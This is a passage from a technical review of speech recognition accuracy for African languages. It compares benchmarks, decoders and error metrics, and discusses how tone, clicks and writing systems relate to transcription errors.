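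Even the fine-tuned models get about a third of words wrong on average, although many of those words are nearly right. The best type of model had an average CER of 9.8%. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap by checking phonetic features, such as whether a consonant is voiced. Their best results for Yoruba were a WER of 78.8% but a phonetic feature error rate of only 15.1%. In Uneme, an endangered language absent from the pre-training data, one model got almost every word wrong but only 26.7% of the features. A reader may be able to guess the intended words from such a transcript, but search engines and voice menus probably can't match the misspelled words to the right ones.

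### How much the decoder matters

Differences in accuracy can come from how systems turn the encoder's output into text, as well as from their training data. Olufemi and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of MMS, which uses CTC, and Whisper, which has a text-generating decoder. The better model seemed to depend on the language family. Whisper-Small was significantly better in four of the five Afro-Asiatic languages, and MMS in five of the six Bantu languages. The decoding method may not explain this pattern, because the models also differ in size, pre-training data and how the researchers fine-tuned them.

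Omnilingual ASR allows a cleaner comparison of decoders because Meta offers two for the same pre-trained encoder, one using CTC and the other a large language model (LLM). After fine-tuning, the LLM version had the lower WER in 18 of the 19 languages, all except Fula, including the six Bantu languages. Its average WER was 31.5%, against 35.0% for the CTC version. Olufemi and colleagues conclude that the pattern across language families probably comes from pre-training rather than from the decoder.

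Their result supports this well for the Bantu languages, where the apparent advantage of CTC disappeared. It is less clear for the Afro-Asiatic languages, where the LLM version led by 6 points, compared with 2 to 3 points in the other groups. The decoder may therefore explain part of Whisper's lead there. The LLM decoder also adds 1.3 billion parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the decoding method. Because the team trained each model only once, differences of about a point could be due to chance.

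On a single processor thread, the more accurate version takes four to five times the length of a recording to transcribe it and needs 10.5 GB of memory. The CTC version runs about four times faster than real time and needs 3.2 GB, so it is the more realistic choice for cheap devices.

### Repetition loops

Olufemi and colleagues also asked native speakers of all 19 languages to review the output of three fine-tuned models: Whisper-Tiny, Whisper-Small and MMS-300M. For each language and model, the reviewers compared 40 recordings with their reference transcripts and the model's output, 20 from the best-scoring quarter and 20 from the worst. In 14 languages they found repetition loops, in which a Whisper model repeats a word or phrase without stopping. In one Soga recording, the model transcribed the beginning correctly and then wrote "emiti" more than 100 times.

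Loops are rare but have a large effect on WER, which counts every inserted word, so 100 extra words in a ten-word sentence add 1,000 percentage points to that sentence's error rate. An automatic count found loops in 1.2% of Whisper-Tiny's outputs and 0.6% of Whisper-Small's, against 0.01% for the Omnilingual model with the LLM decoder. The CTC models had almost none, because CTC writes at most one symbol per frame, which limits the length of its output. The researchers ran Whisper without the repetition penalty that developers can add, so loops may be rarer in finished products.

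MMS made errors that a reader can often correct, such as splitting the Acholi word "kacato" into "ka cato" and writing "ofarol" for "ovarol". The audit's reviewers were volunteers rather than trained linguists, and the team did not measure how often the reviewers agreed, so the audit is better evidence of which errors occur than of how common they are.

### Commercial systems

Researchers at Intron Health ran three recent tests that include commercial systems. The company makes Sahara, one of the recognisers in the tests, so Sahara's lead over competitors deserves more scrutiny than the other results.

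*AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni et al., 2026) compared ten systems on about 80 hours of mostly read speech in 20 languages, including Arabic and African-accented French. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a word error rate above 100% in 14 of the 18 sub-Saharan languages, and Whisper-large-v3 ranged from 45% in Afrikaans to 166% in Amharic. On English audiobooks, GPT-4o's error rate was 9.6% and Whisper's was 3.5%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did far better than GPT-4o in most languages, with error rates of 16% in Swahili and 27% in Zulu, but its error rate in Southern Sotho was 161%.

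General-purpose models that accept audio, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, fail in ways that ordinary speech recognisers usually do not. Awobade and colleagues found that they often summarised or paraphrased the speaker, and sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it. But these models can improve quickly. On NaijaVoices recordings, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a word error rate of 52% in Hausa, 87% in Igbo and 78% in Yoruba, while Gemini 3 Flash had 29%, 50% and 36%.

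*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), a second version of the benchmark, contains about 180 hours of unscripted speech from WAXAL, African Next Voices and public recordings such as podcasts. Across 14 languages, Sahara-v2 had an average error rate of 23.8%, compared with 32.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 32.2% for the CTC version of Omnilingual-7B. Sahara-v2 was the most accurate system in nine languages, Gemini in Amharic, Hausa and Ganda, and Omnilingual in Xhosa and Zulu. Sahara-v2's error rate ranged from 6.6% in Kinyarwanda to 39.3% in Ganda.

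The way the test data was cleaned may have favoured Sahara. The team ran its own best-performing model on WAXAL and African Next Voices, listened to the recordings with unusually high error rates, and removed the faulty ones, about 10% of the total. If that model was Sahara-v2, as its scores suggest, faulty recordings that only its competitors transcribed badly would have stayed in the test. Checking by ear limits this bias but does not eliminate it.

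The team also measured errors on sentences that contain numbers or names, which matter for services such as banking.

| System | WER, sentences with numbers | WER, sentences with names | WER, general speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara-v2 | 20.3 | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Omnilingual-7B (CTC) | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.1 | 31.7 | 32.8 |

These figures are weak evidence for Awobade and colleagues' claim that numbers and names are a critical weakness. They include errors anywhere in a sentence, so they do not show how often the number or name itself was wrong. Also, only Sahara-v2 did worse on sentences with numbers or names than on general speech. The comparison by subject, from agriculture to telecommunications, is even weaker, because Gemini assigned the subject labels and only 42% were correct in a sample that people checked.

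The most recent of Intron's three tests covers speech that mixes an African language with English. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of this speech from YouTube videos and podcasts and tested five systems on 12 languages. They told each system which language was dominant in each recording, which is more help than it would usually get in practice.

| System | Average WER, 12 languages | Lowest | Highest |
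|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara V2.5 | 35.9 | 24.6 (Amharic) | 49.3 (Zulu) |
| Omnilingual-7B (LLM) | 51.5 | 30.4 (Afrikaans) | 85.3 (Ganda) |
| Gemini 3.6 | 55.1 | 36.4 (Swahili) | 96.0 (Ganda) |
| ElevenLabs | 56.5 | 26.0 (Afrikaans) | 90.7 (Ganda) |
| Sahara V2 | 59.9 | 34.5 (Akan) | 90.0 (Ganda) |

The recogniser from ElevenLabs, a speech technology company, has a WER of 5.8% on the English recordings of Srivastav and colleagues, so its error rate here is almost ten times as high. Sahara V2 had the best average in AfriVox-v2 but the worst in AfriSwitch, and its error rate in Kinyarwanda rose from 6.6% to 56.3%. Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that training aimed at African languages predicts accuracy better than model size or the number of supported languages. The lead of Sahara V2.5 fits that conclusion, but Sahara V2 is also Africa-focused and came last. Without details of how the two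 versions' training differed, outsiders cannot tell what produced the improvement.

Average error rates can also hide omitted phrases. In one Swahili recording about building work, the speaker used the English term "plaster work" several times. Omnilingual-7B left it out each time and produced a fluent Swahili sentence with the subject missing. Such omissions barely change the WER because most words in these recordings are in the African language.

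### Averages over many models

Muchai and colleagues built PazaBench from six public collections, with 199,438 test recordings in 39 languages. The best systems had median word error rates of 34% (Omnilingual-7B with an LLM decoder) and 52% (MMS-1B), while Whisper-large-v3 had 98%.

Muchai and colleagues also report median error rates by language family, which are much higher:

| Family | Languages | Median CER | Median WER |
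|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European (Afrikaans) | 1 | 56.1 | 96.3 |
| Niger-Congo | 26 | 66.5 | 98.9 |
| Nilo-Saharan | 3 | 79.0 | 99.8 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |

These medians pool all 52 models, so they do not show how well current technology handles each family. Eleven models, all versions of Omnilingual ASR or MMS, have median error rates between 32% and 54%. The other 41 each get at least 96% of words wrong in the median language, so the family medians fall among models that transcribe almost nothing correctly.

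According to the benchmark, 19 of the 52 models were trained only on English. An English model writes Latin letters, some of which will match a Zulu or Lingala transcript by chance, but hardly any can match a transcript in the Ethiopic or Arabic script, which Amharic, Tigrinya and Arabic use. The high CER for Afro-Asiatic languages is therefore partly due to including models that cannot write those scripts. Muchai and colleagues infer from their pooled results that script and spelling can matter more than the amount of training data, but these medians cannot support that conclusion.

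The team repeated its statistical tests without the 19 English-only models, and all the differences remained significant. Removing those models is not enough to make the comparison fair, because 22 of the remaining 33 still have median error rates of 96% or more. The labels are also unreliable. PazaBench counts NVIDIA's Parakeet v3 as English-only and Canary-Qwen as multilingual, while Srivastav and colleagues list Parakeet v3 with 25 languages and Canary-Qwen with one. A fair comparison of families would use only models trained to transcribe the languages in question.

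Averages across languages can also mislead. *Voice of a Continent* (2025) presents SimbaBench, a benchmark with 56 transcription test sets in 46 languages. MMS averaged a word error rate (WER) of 75.9%, SeamlessM4T 146.7% and Whisper 611.9%. Wrong and missing words can contribute at most 100% to WER, so more than 500 points of Whisper's average must come from extra words it inserted. In Akuapem Twi, which Whisper does not support, its WER was 1,181%. Whisper's average therefore reflects how much surplus text it produced more than how much speech it recognised.

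The SimbaBench team then fine-tuned five models on about five hours of transcribed speech per language. The best of them, based on SeamlessM4T, lowered the average error rate to 41.7%. Several languages, including Tigrinya and Susu, still had error rates above 100%.

### Why scores for the same language differ

Scores for the same language differ more between test sets than between most systems. The next table shows the WER of 7-billion-parameter Omnilingual models on four test sets. Part of the variation comes from the use of different decoders, CTC for both AfriVox versions and LLM for WAXAL and AfriSwitch.

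| Language | AfriVox (mostly read) | WAXAL (picture descriptions) | AfriVox-v2 (unscripted) | AfriSwitch (mixed with English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 23.6 | 34.1 | 32.7 | 52.0 |
| Ganda | 22.4 | 31.9 | 42.2 | 85.3 |
| Yoruba | 32.0 | – | 36.1 | 70.3 |
| Shona | 20.3 | 25.4 | 28.6 | – |
| Swahili | 17.4 | – | 7.8 | 39.2 |
| Akan | 52.5 | 47.2 | 44.7 | 37.4 |

Read speech is usually easier to transcribe. Olufemi and colleagues also tested Omnilingual-7B on the read sentences of FLEURS. Its WER was 12.1% in Lingala and 15.9% in Amharic, compared with 35.3% and 34.1% on WAXAL. In Ganda and Oromo, its WER was higher on FLEURS than on WAXAL, but the Oromo test had only 41 recordings. Part of Omnilingual's advantage on FLEURS may come from having trained on other FLEURS recordings.

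A study of Fongbe, a tonal language of Benin, shows the risk of relying on clean recordings. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) describes a recogniser trained on 12 hours of carefully prepared speech, with a word error rate of 9.5% on similar material. People rated 50 of its transcripts of YouTube audio at an average of 36.5 out of 100, compared with 57.4 for Hausa transcripts. Quality ratings and word error rates are on different scales, but a system that gets nine words in ten right should score much higher than 36.5.

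Audio quality also affects accuracy. In SimbaBench, MMS had a WER of 31.3% on a set of high-quality Zulu recordings and 70.1% on a set of Zulu telephone recordings.

A model trained on the recordings used to test it has an unfair advantage, and this is hard to rule out when the recordings come from public datasets. NaijaVoices, for instance, has no fixed test set, so Muchai and colleagues sampled 3% of the whole corpus for PazaBench. Any model trained on the full public corpus was therefore trained on those recordings, which make up 29% of the benchmark.

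AfriVox-v2 has a similar weakness, because more than half of its test speech comes from African Next Voices, which Omnilingual ASR was also trained on. Where that project had not set test recordings aside, Awobade and colleagues chose their own, and Meta may have trained on some of them. The CTC version of Omnilingual-7B scored 10.4% on the new Kinyarwanda recordings and 22.2% on the older, mostly read ones. The team suspects that the model's training data included some of the new recordings or similar material. But Gemini and Sahara-v2 also did much better on the new recordings, so those recordings may be easier to transcribe.

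For the first AfriVox, Awobade and colleagues looked for signs of overlap between training and test data in African-accented English. Whisper's WER was 10% to 13% on two older public datasets and 19% to 26% on two newer ones. Whisper may have learned from the older recordings, or the newer ones may be harder. One of the newer datasets consists of noisy parliamentary debates with overlapping speakers. Srivastav and colleagues reduce the problem in their English tests by using several datasets, so that an unusually good result on one stands out. Few African languages have enough independent test sets for this.

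Awobade and colleagues removed accents and tone marks before scoring the first AfriVox, whereas Ashungafac and colleagues kept them for AfriSwitch. Without its marks, the Yoruba string "igba" can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg", so removing them gives a system credit for a word it has not fully identified. Sahara-v2 had a WER of 17.7% in Yoruba on AfriVox and 89.7% on AfriSwitch. The scoring rules and the harder recordings each explain part of that gap, but the published figures do not show how much.

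Mixed-language speech can be transcribed in more than one script. In an Amharic recording that mentions Yale University and Williams College, the human transcriber wrote those names in Latin letters, while Gemini and Omnilingual wrote them in Ethiopic script. The scoring program counted the names as errors even though both systems had recognised them. Ashungafac and colleagues had linguists write rules for acceptable spelling variants in each of the 12 languages, which should make their scores fairer than a generic procedure. They did not publish the rules, so other researchers cannot score a new system in exactly the same way.

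## Which features of African languages the training data leave out

Caubrière and Gauthier argue that a shortage of hours of training speech is only part of the problem. They write that African speech has features found in no other languages, so a model trained mainly on European speech would lack some sounds and patterns altogether. The linguists they cite, Clements and Rialland (2008), are more cautious. Their *Africa as a phonological area* divides the continent into six zones, each with sound patterns that are common inside the zone and much rarer outside it. They had first planned to describe what is typical of Africa as a whole but soon found this unrealistic.

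### Consonants and vowels

A speaker makes a labial-velar stop by closing the lips and pressing the back of the tongue against the soft palate at almost the same moment, so that k and p, or g and b, come out as one sound. In Guébie, a language of Ivory Coast, "gbala" means "climb" or "sew", depending on the tone. The Yoruba letter p stands for kp. *The lexical distribution of labial-velar stops* (Idiatov and Van de Velde, 2021) found these stops in 545 of the 1,110 African languages in its sample.

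Having a sound is different from using it often. For 315 of those languages, Idiatov and Van de Velde compared the number of labial-velar stops in a word list with the number to expect if every consonant were equally common:

$$F = \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}} \times 100\%, \qquad \text{expected} = \frac{T}{P} \times P_{LV}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of consonants in the list, $P$ is the number of different consonants in the language, and $P_{LV}$ is how many of those are labial-velar. If a language has 20 consonants, two of them labial-velar, a list with 5,000 consonants should contain 500 labial-velar stops. The median language had 42.5% of the expected number, or about 212 in this example. Labial-velar stops are ordinary consonants in Yoruba, but in many languages they occur mostly in expressive words, such as "kpótókpòtò", the sound of slippers in the Nkundo variety of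 Mongo, a Bantu language of the Congo. Encyclopaedia sentences contain few such words, so collections of read speech probably have even fewer of these stops than everyday speech.

To make an implosive consonant, a speaker lowers the larynx while the lips or tongue block the mouth, and a little air moves inwards when the closure opens. Hyman, Rolle and Sande (2019), in *Niger-Congo Linguistic Features and Typology*, describe implosives as very common in Niger-Congo and also in many Chadic and Nilo-Saharan languages. The ɓ in the Fula word "worɓe" ("men") is one. In Ega, a language of Ivory Coast, "ùgbò" (a cooking pot) and "ùɠɓò" (a kind of mouse) differ only in the implosive in the second word. Yoruba, Akan and Ewe have no implosives.

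Of these features, clicks come closest to being found only in African languages. To make a click, the speaker traps air between two closures of the tongue and releases the front one. The q in the Zulu word "iqanda" ("egg") is a click. Xhosa has 15 click consonants by one count, and !Xóõ, a Khoisan language, has about 80. Within Niger-Congo, only the southernmost Bantu languages have clicks.

Some languages also have two sets of vowels, one pronounced with the root of the tongue pushed forward and the other with it pulled back, and each word uses vowels from only one set. Linguists call this tongue-root harmony. In Degema, a language of Nigeria, the prefix that turns a verb into a noun is "o-" in "oɗeginɜ" ("one that is old") but "ɔ-" in "ɔtɛvtɛv" ("one that is short"). *Areal patterns in the vowel systems of the Macro-Sudan Belt*, a survey of 681 language varieties, places this harmony in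 three separate zones, in the far west, in West Africa and in East Africa. The main acoustic cue is the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which also distinguishes "ee" from "ah" in European languages, so a model trained on European speech may already respond to it.

Nasal vowels are common in West African languages and also well represented in the training data. According to Hyman and colleagues, 53% of 473 West African languages use them to distinguish words, compared with about a fifth to a quarter of languages worldwide. French and Polish have them too, and both are among the best-represented languages in XLS-R's training data. Clicks and labial-velar stops are scarce. XLS-R's clicks come from 56 hours of Zulu, about one hour in every 7,800 of its training data, and its labial-velar stops come mainly from 75 hours of Yoruba. Swahili and Afrikaans, the only African languages with transcribed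 hours in Whisper's 2022 data, have neither type of sound.

### Tone and word structure

The tonal languages of the Niger-Congo family distinguish two to five pitch levels. Dan, spoken in Ivory Coast, has five, so the syllable "kaa" can mean "scabies", "scratch" or "reed", or be one of two forms of the plural "you", depending on its pitch. A few Niger-Congo languages, including Swahili, Wolof and Fula, have no tone.

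Tone often marks grammatical distinctions as well. In Guébie, "I ate coconuts" and "I eat coconuts" differ only in the pitch of the verb. In Igbo, "ìtè àtọ́" means "three pots", but a higher pitch on the end of the first word and the start of the second changes the meaning to "third pot". Without tone marks, the two phrases look identical, so a transcript that omits the marks can follow the spelling rules and still lose the difference.

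Bantu languages sort nouns into grammatical classes. A noun typically carries one of about 20 prefixes, and other words in the sentence take matching ones. In Herero, spoken in Namibia, "the small stick is broken" is "okati okatiti kakoyoka", with "ka" in all three words. Changing the prefix can also change a noun's meaning. In Lusoga, a Ugandan language, "omuti" is a tree, "akati" a small tree and "oluti" a tall, thin one.

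Verbs in some African languages can take several prefixes and suffixes at once. The Chichewa verb "anamangiridwa" consists of a- (he), -na- (recent past), -mang- (tie), -ir- (for someone), -idw- (passive) and a final vowel, and means that someone tied something for him. Yoruba and Ewe, by contrast, have few prefixes or suffixes. Word structure adds no special sounds for an encoder to represent, so it matters more for the part of the system that writes the text, and for WER, which rises with word length.

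### What the 48% figure counts

Caubrière and Gauthier's claim that 48% of the features in the World Atlas of Language Structures are missing from datasets comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two research catalogues and the number of Wikipedia articles. Each of the atlas's 192 features has several possible values. For tone, they are no tones, a simple tone system and a complex one. Of the 1,139 values, 549 (48%) occur in languages in the three classes with the least data but in no languages in the other three.

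The figure therefore counts values, not features, and a feature with one missing value may have several others that are well covered. It also gives little information about sounds. The features with the most missing values concern where negative words go in a sentence. Tone can't be a missing feature, because Mandarin, a tonal language, is in the class with the most data.

The study also did not measure hours of recorded speech. Maltese and Zulu are in the same low-data class, yet XLS-R's training data has about 160 times as much speech in Maltese as in Zulu. The same classification is the source of an often-repeated estimate that 88% of the world's languages are "left behind", with almost no data of either kind. Dahalo, a Kenyan language with clicks, is one of them. These findings are good reasons to worry about language technology in general, but they do not support applying the 48% figure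 to speech encoders.

### Tone in encoders trained on other languages

An encoder might still represent a feature that is missing from its training data. Researchers test this with probes. For tone, they freeze a pre-trained encoder, run recordings with known tones through it, and train a small classifier to identify the tone from the encoder's vectors. If the classifier succeeds on new recordings, the vectors must carry information about tone.

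Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, probed five encoders, each trained on one language. Two were trained on languages without lexical tone (English and French) and three on languages with it (Mandarin, Cantonese and Vietnamese). The researchers trained a classifier to identify the tones of Mandarin syllables and tested it on syllables that were not in its training data, so it could not simply learn which tone usually goes with which syllable.

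Every layer of all five encoders outperformed classifiers that used only pitch curves or standard acoustic measurements. The encoders trained on tonal languages did better overall, and the accuracy of the English and French ones fell sharply in their final layers. But training on one tonal language did not always help with another. On Vietnamese tones, the Mandarin encoder did about as well as the English one, and the Cantonese encoder did slightly better.

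English speakers also use pitch to mark questions and emphasis, which may be why an English encoder can represent Mandarin tone. The encoder is trained to use any information that helps it predict the hidden audio, whether or not that information distinguishes words.

Shen and colleagues tested no African language, but Osakuade and King included Yoruba in *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (2024). They compared HuBERT, trained only on English, with XLS-R, whose training data include about 22 tone languages, Yoruba among them. They measured tone classification with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. On Yoruba, HuBERT scored 0.86 and XLS-R 0.89. On this evidence, training on 75 hours of Yoruba and on many other languages improved Yoruba tone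 classification very little.

That result probably overstates somewhat how well both encoders represent tone. All the recordings were Bible readings by a single speaker, whose high tones always have roughly the same pitch. The encoders' vectors also reflect neighbouring sounds, so a classifier might recognise a frequent word and infer its tones. Shen and colleagues guarded against part of this problem, but Osakuade and King describe only an ordinary 80/20 split between training and test data.

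### What happens when vectors become units

Some systems replace the encoder's vectors with a limited set of discrete units so that a language model can treat speech like text. The usual method is k-means, a clustering algorithm also used in HuBERT's training, which replaces each vector with the nearest of, for example, 200 or 500 cluster centres. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) repeated their test with AfriHuBERT in place of the earlier encoders. The table gives the F1 scores for identifying Yoruba vowels and tones before and after the vectors are replaced.

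| Test | Vowels, vectors | Vowels, units | Tones, vectors | Tones, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 200 units (2024) | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| XLS-R, 200 units (2024) | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| AfriHuBERT, 500 units (2026) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| AfriHuBERT, 50 + 450 units (2026) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Osakuade and King concluded in 2024 that discrete units lose substantial tone information. Their Mandarin results suggest that tone is especially affected, but in Yoruba the vowel scores fell as far as the tone scores. The 2026 test gives much clearer evidence of a problem specific to tone, with tone scores dropping from 0.92 to 0.77 while vowel scores barely changed. One difference is that the 2026 classifiers received the vector at the centre of each cluster, not only the cluster's number.

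Osakuade and King think clustering loses tone information because pitch changes the vectors less than the choice of vowel does. K-means groups vectors by overall distance, so the vowel largely determines which cluster a vector joins. Adding clusters helps only gradually. In Mandarin, going from 1,000 to 5,000 clusters raised the tone score from 0.80 to 0.87.

The last row of the table shows a better use of the same number of units. The researchers averaged the vectors within each vowel and sorted the averages into 50 clusters, which mostly captured vowel identity. They then subtracted the cluster centre from each original vector and sorted the remainders into 450 clusters. With the vowel mostly removed, differences in pitch had more effect on the second set of clusters. The method requires knowing where each vowel begins and ends, which may be hard to determine for a language with few resources.

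HuBERT-style models learn from labels made by k-means clustering, so if the clusters blur tone, the labels contain less of it. AfriHuBERT learned from such labels, yet its vectors still carry enough information for a tone score of 0.92. Most recognisers use these vectors directly, so the loss matters most for speech synthesis and translation systems that pass on only the cluster units.

### From representing tone to writing it

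An encoder can represent tone even if the finished recogniser gets it wrong, as the best Yoruba system in the tests by Chen, Adeleke and Downey often did. Fine-tuning may matter more than what the encoder learned before it. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning for transcription improved tone information in the Mandarin and Vietnamese encoders and reduced it in the English one. They suggest that training keeps the information needed to produce the written output, and writing English does not require tone information.

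Kim, Um and Kim (2025), in *How Far Do SSL Speech Models Listen for Tone?*, found a similar ranking for Burmese, Thai, Lao and Vietnamese. Fine-tuning XLS-R to transcribe the language being tested gave the best tone scores, followed by fine-tuning on Mandarin. Fine-tuning on English also helped a little, contrary to the result of Shen and colleagues, who started with an English encoder, whereas XLS-R is multilingual. Fine-tuning to recognise emotions, speakers or gender made almost no difference.

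If Shen and colleagues' explanation is right, fine-tuning on African-language transcripts without tone marks could weaken an encoder's representation of tone, even though the speakers use tone. Neither study tested this or included an African language.

### Clicks and other rare consonants

Researchers have mainly probed for tone, mostly in Asian languages, and there seems to be no comparable test for clicks, implosives or labial-velar stops. Transcription scores offer some indirect evidence. Caubrière and Gauthier's pre-training data included none of the click languages by name, although 10,272 of its nearly 60,000 hours had no language label. After fine-tuning on FLEURS, their model nevertheless had a character error rate of 9.6% in Zulu and 9.9% in Xhosa, lower than its averages for all 20 languages (13.8%) and for the five it had been pre-trained on (11.2%).

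The second-highest CER, 20.3%, was in Afrikaans, a Germanic language with none of the features described above. Afrikaans also has the fewest training recordings in FLEURS, which may better explain its high error. Across the 20 languages, therefore, unfamiliar consonants do not consistently coincide with high error.

This evidence is weak on clicks. Click letters make up little of a Zulu text, so a model could get many of them wrong and still have a low overall CER. Fine-tuning also adjusted the whole encoder using several hours of Zulu and Xhosa, so the scores show that a model can transcribe clicks after some training, not that it represented them beforehand. Counting errors on the letters c, q and x would measure accuracy on clicks more directly.

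### Sound and spelling

Luo and Yoruba show why error rates are a poor measure of how hard a language's sounds are. Luo has tone and tongue-root harmony, but its usual spelling marks neither. Yoruba spelling marks tone with accents and some vowels with dots. Neither language was in Caubrière and Gauthier's pre-training data, and their model's character error rate was 8.2% in Luo and 23.5% in Yoruba, the highest of any language tested. Part of the gap may come from the extra marks the system has to write in Yoruba.

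*Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024), by Chihiro Taguchi and David Chiang, compared speech recognition errors across 25 languages with 15 writing systems. Taguchi and Chiang fine-tuned XLSR-53, the predecessor of XLS-R, on each language and compared the character error rate with four measures. Three described the writing system: the number of different characters, how unpredictable they are, and how far the script records words or parts of words rather than sounds. The fourth was the number of distinct sounds in the language. Languages with more complex writing systems tended to have more errors, but languages with more sounds did not. The number of sounds does not show whether the encoder's training data contained them, so the result does not rule out a problem with particular rare sounds.

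Native-speaker reviewers in Olufemi and colleagues' study of spontaneous speech suspected that special letters and accents, which many West African languages use to write tone and vowel quality, caused errors. To check, the team compared the share of these characters in the transcripts of the 17 Latin-script languages with the error rates of its most accurate model. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.04 for WER and 0.28 for CER, and neither was statistically significant. With 17 languages, the test could have detected only a strong relationship. Each language also had at least 25 hours of transcribed training speech, and special letters may be harder to learn with less data.

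Taguchi and Chiang's finding does not contradict this, because their sample included Chinese and Japanese, whose scripts have thousands of characters. Adding a few letters to the Latin alphabet is a much smaller change.

Particular letters can still matter in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana that had the highest error rate in Olufemi and colleagues' study. Its transcripts use two nearly identical letters, ʊ and ʋ, for one vowel, but treating them as the same letter lowered the WER by less than a point. Merging special vowel letters with plain ones such as u lowered it by 10 to 13 points. In languages with tongue-root harmony, ʊ and u usually stand for vowels with different tongue-root positions, so some of these errors may occur because the vowels are hard to tell apart by sound. The WER was still about 60% after this merger, so most of the errors must have other causes.

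The Ethiopic script, also called Ge'ez, mainly affects how errors are counted. Because each character includes a vowel, words have few characters and CER is high relative to WER. For the most accurate model, the CER was 0.41 times the WER in Amharic and 0.43 times in Tigrinya, compared with 0.17 in Shona and 0.25 in Ganda. At these ratios, a recogniser with the same WER in Amharic and Shona would have a CER more than twice as high in Amharic. This supports Muchai and colleagues' view that script raises the CER of Afro-Asiatic languages. But Caubrière and Gauthier's CER for Amharic on FLEURS was 14.9%, close to their average, so the script does not always lead to a poor score.

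Some Yoruba transcripts in FLEURS also omit tone marks. In one sentence that Alabi and colleagues examined, the reference transcript has "ikede naa" ("the announcement"), where AfriHuBERT wrote the standard spelling, "ìkéde náà". The training transcripts have the same fault, so a model fine-tuned on them gets inconsistent examples of when to write tone.

AfriHuBERT's CER was 11.2% on the standard dialect in YORÙLECT, the carefully checked Yoruba dataset that Alabi and colleagues used for their second comparison. Caubrière and Gauthier's CER on FLEURS was more than twice as high, at 23.5%, although the encoders, recordings and training set-ups also differed. The difference suggests that much of Yoruba's apparent difficulty comes from inconsistent transcripts, which more Yoruba speech in pre-training would not fix.

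## Correlations between training hours, language similarity and error

Researchers can look for the effects of under-representation without training a new multilingual model. They measure a released model's errors in many languages, then check whether errors are lower for languages that have more hours of training speech or are more similar to those in the training data. This method takes little compute and covers dozens of languages, but even a strong correlation may be caused by something other than under-representation.

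### A finding about written text

Caubrière and Gauthier took the idea that transfer works better between similar languages from a study of text, *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019). Pires and colleagues used a language model that Google had trained on Wikipedia pages in 104 languages. They fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in one language, then tested it on another without further training. Their 41 languages included none from sub-Saharan Africa.

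Similarity here is the number of word-order features, out of six in the World Atlas of Language Structures, that two languages share. Accuracy rose with the number of shared features. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for two common word orders.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on subject–verb–object languages | Tested on subject–object–verb languages |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object languages | 81.6 | 66.5 |
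| Subject–object–verb languages | 64.0 | 64.2 |

A shared word order reduced error only in the first row. Models fine-tuned on verb-final languages were about equally inaccurate on both types. Common descent may explain part of the reduction in the first row, because 19 of the 24 subject–verb–object languages are Indo-European, while the ten verb-final languages come from six families.

Caubrière and Gauthier applied the finding to speech, but all six features concern grammar rather than sound, so that claim needs evidence from speech. Later work on text broadly supports the original finding. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that adding related languages helps a language with little data but can hurt one with a lot.

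### Whisper's errors and its training hours

The best-known evidence on training hours comes from Whisper's release in 2022, when Radford and colleagues compared the model's zero-shot WER in each FLEURS language with the hours of transcribed speech in that language in its training data. The squared correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.83, meaning that hours statistically account for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of WER.

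Such a line has the form

$$\log \mathrm{WER} = a + b \log H, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\mathrm{WER}_2}{\mathrm{WER}_1} = \left(\frac{H_2}{H_1}\right)^{b}$$

where $H$ is the number of hours, $a$ sets the line's height and $b$ is its slope. As an illustration, take a slope of −0.3. Ten times the hours then multiplies the error by $10^{-0.3}$, which is about 0.5. A language with 10 hours and a WER of 80% would reach 40% at 100 hours and 20% at 1,000. The first halving takes 90 extra hours and the second takes 900.

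Whisper's word error rate halves with every sixteenfold increase in training hours, a log-log slope of −0.25. If hours alone caused the trend, halving the error rate would take about 86 hours of Swahili, up from 5.4, and about 7 million hours of English. Extra recordings would therefore reduce errors most in the languages that have the fewest.

Languages with similar training hours can still have very different error rates. Rouditchenko and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v2 on FLEURS and found a WER of 8.0% in Ukrainian, 12.3% in Vietnamese and 17.1% in Arabic, each with about 700 hours. On the trend line, the twofold gap between Ukrainian and Arabic would correspond to a sixteenfold difference in hours. Radford and colleagues note that many of the languages with unexpectedly high error, such as Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, have their own scripts and are distant from the Indo-European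 languages that dominate the data. They suggest that the cause could be weaker transfer from other languages, a poor fit with Whisper's tokenizer, or uneven data quality, but their comparison cannot separate the three.

The link was much weaker for translation into English. The squared correlation between hours of translation data and BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference, was only 0.24. The researchers attribute this partly to mislabelled data. Welsh appeared to have 9,000 hours, more than French or Spanish, but most of it was English audio that the language detector had misidentified as Welsh.

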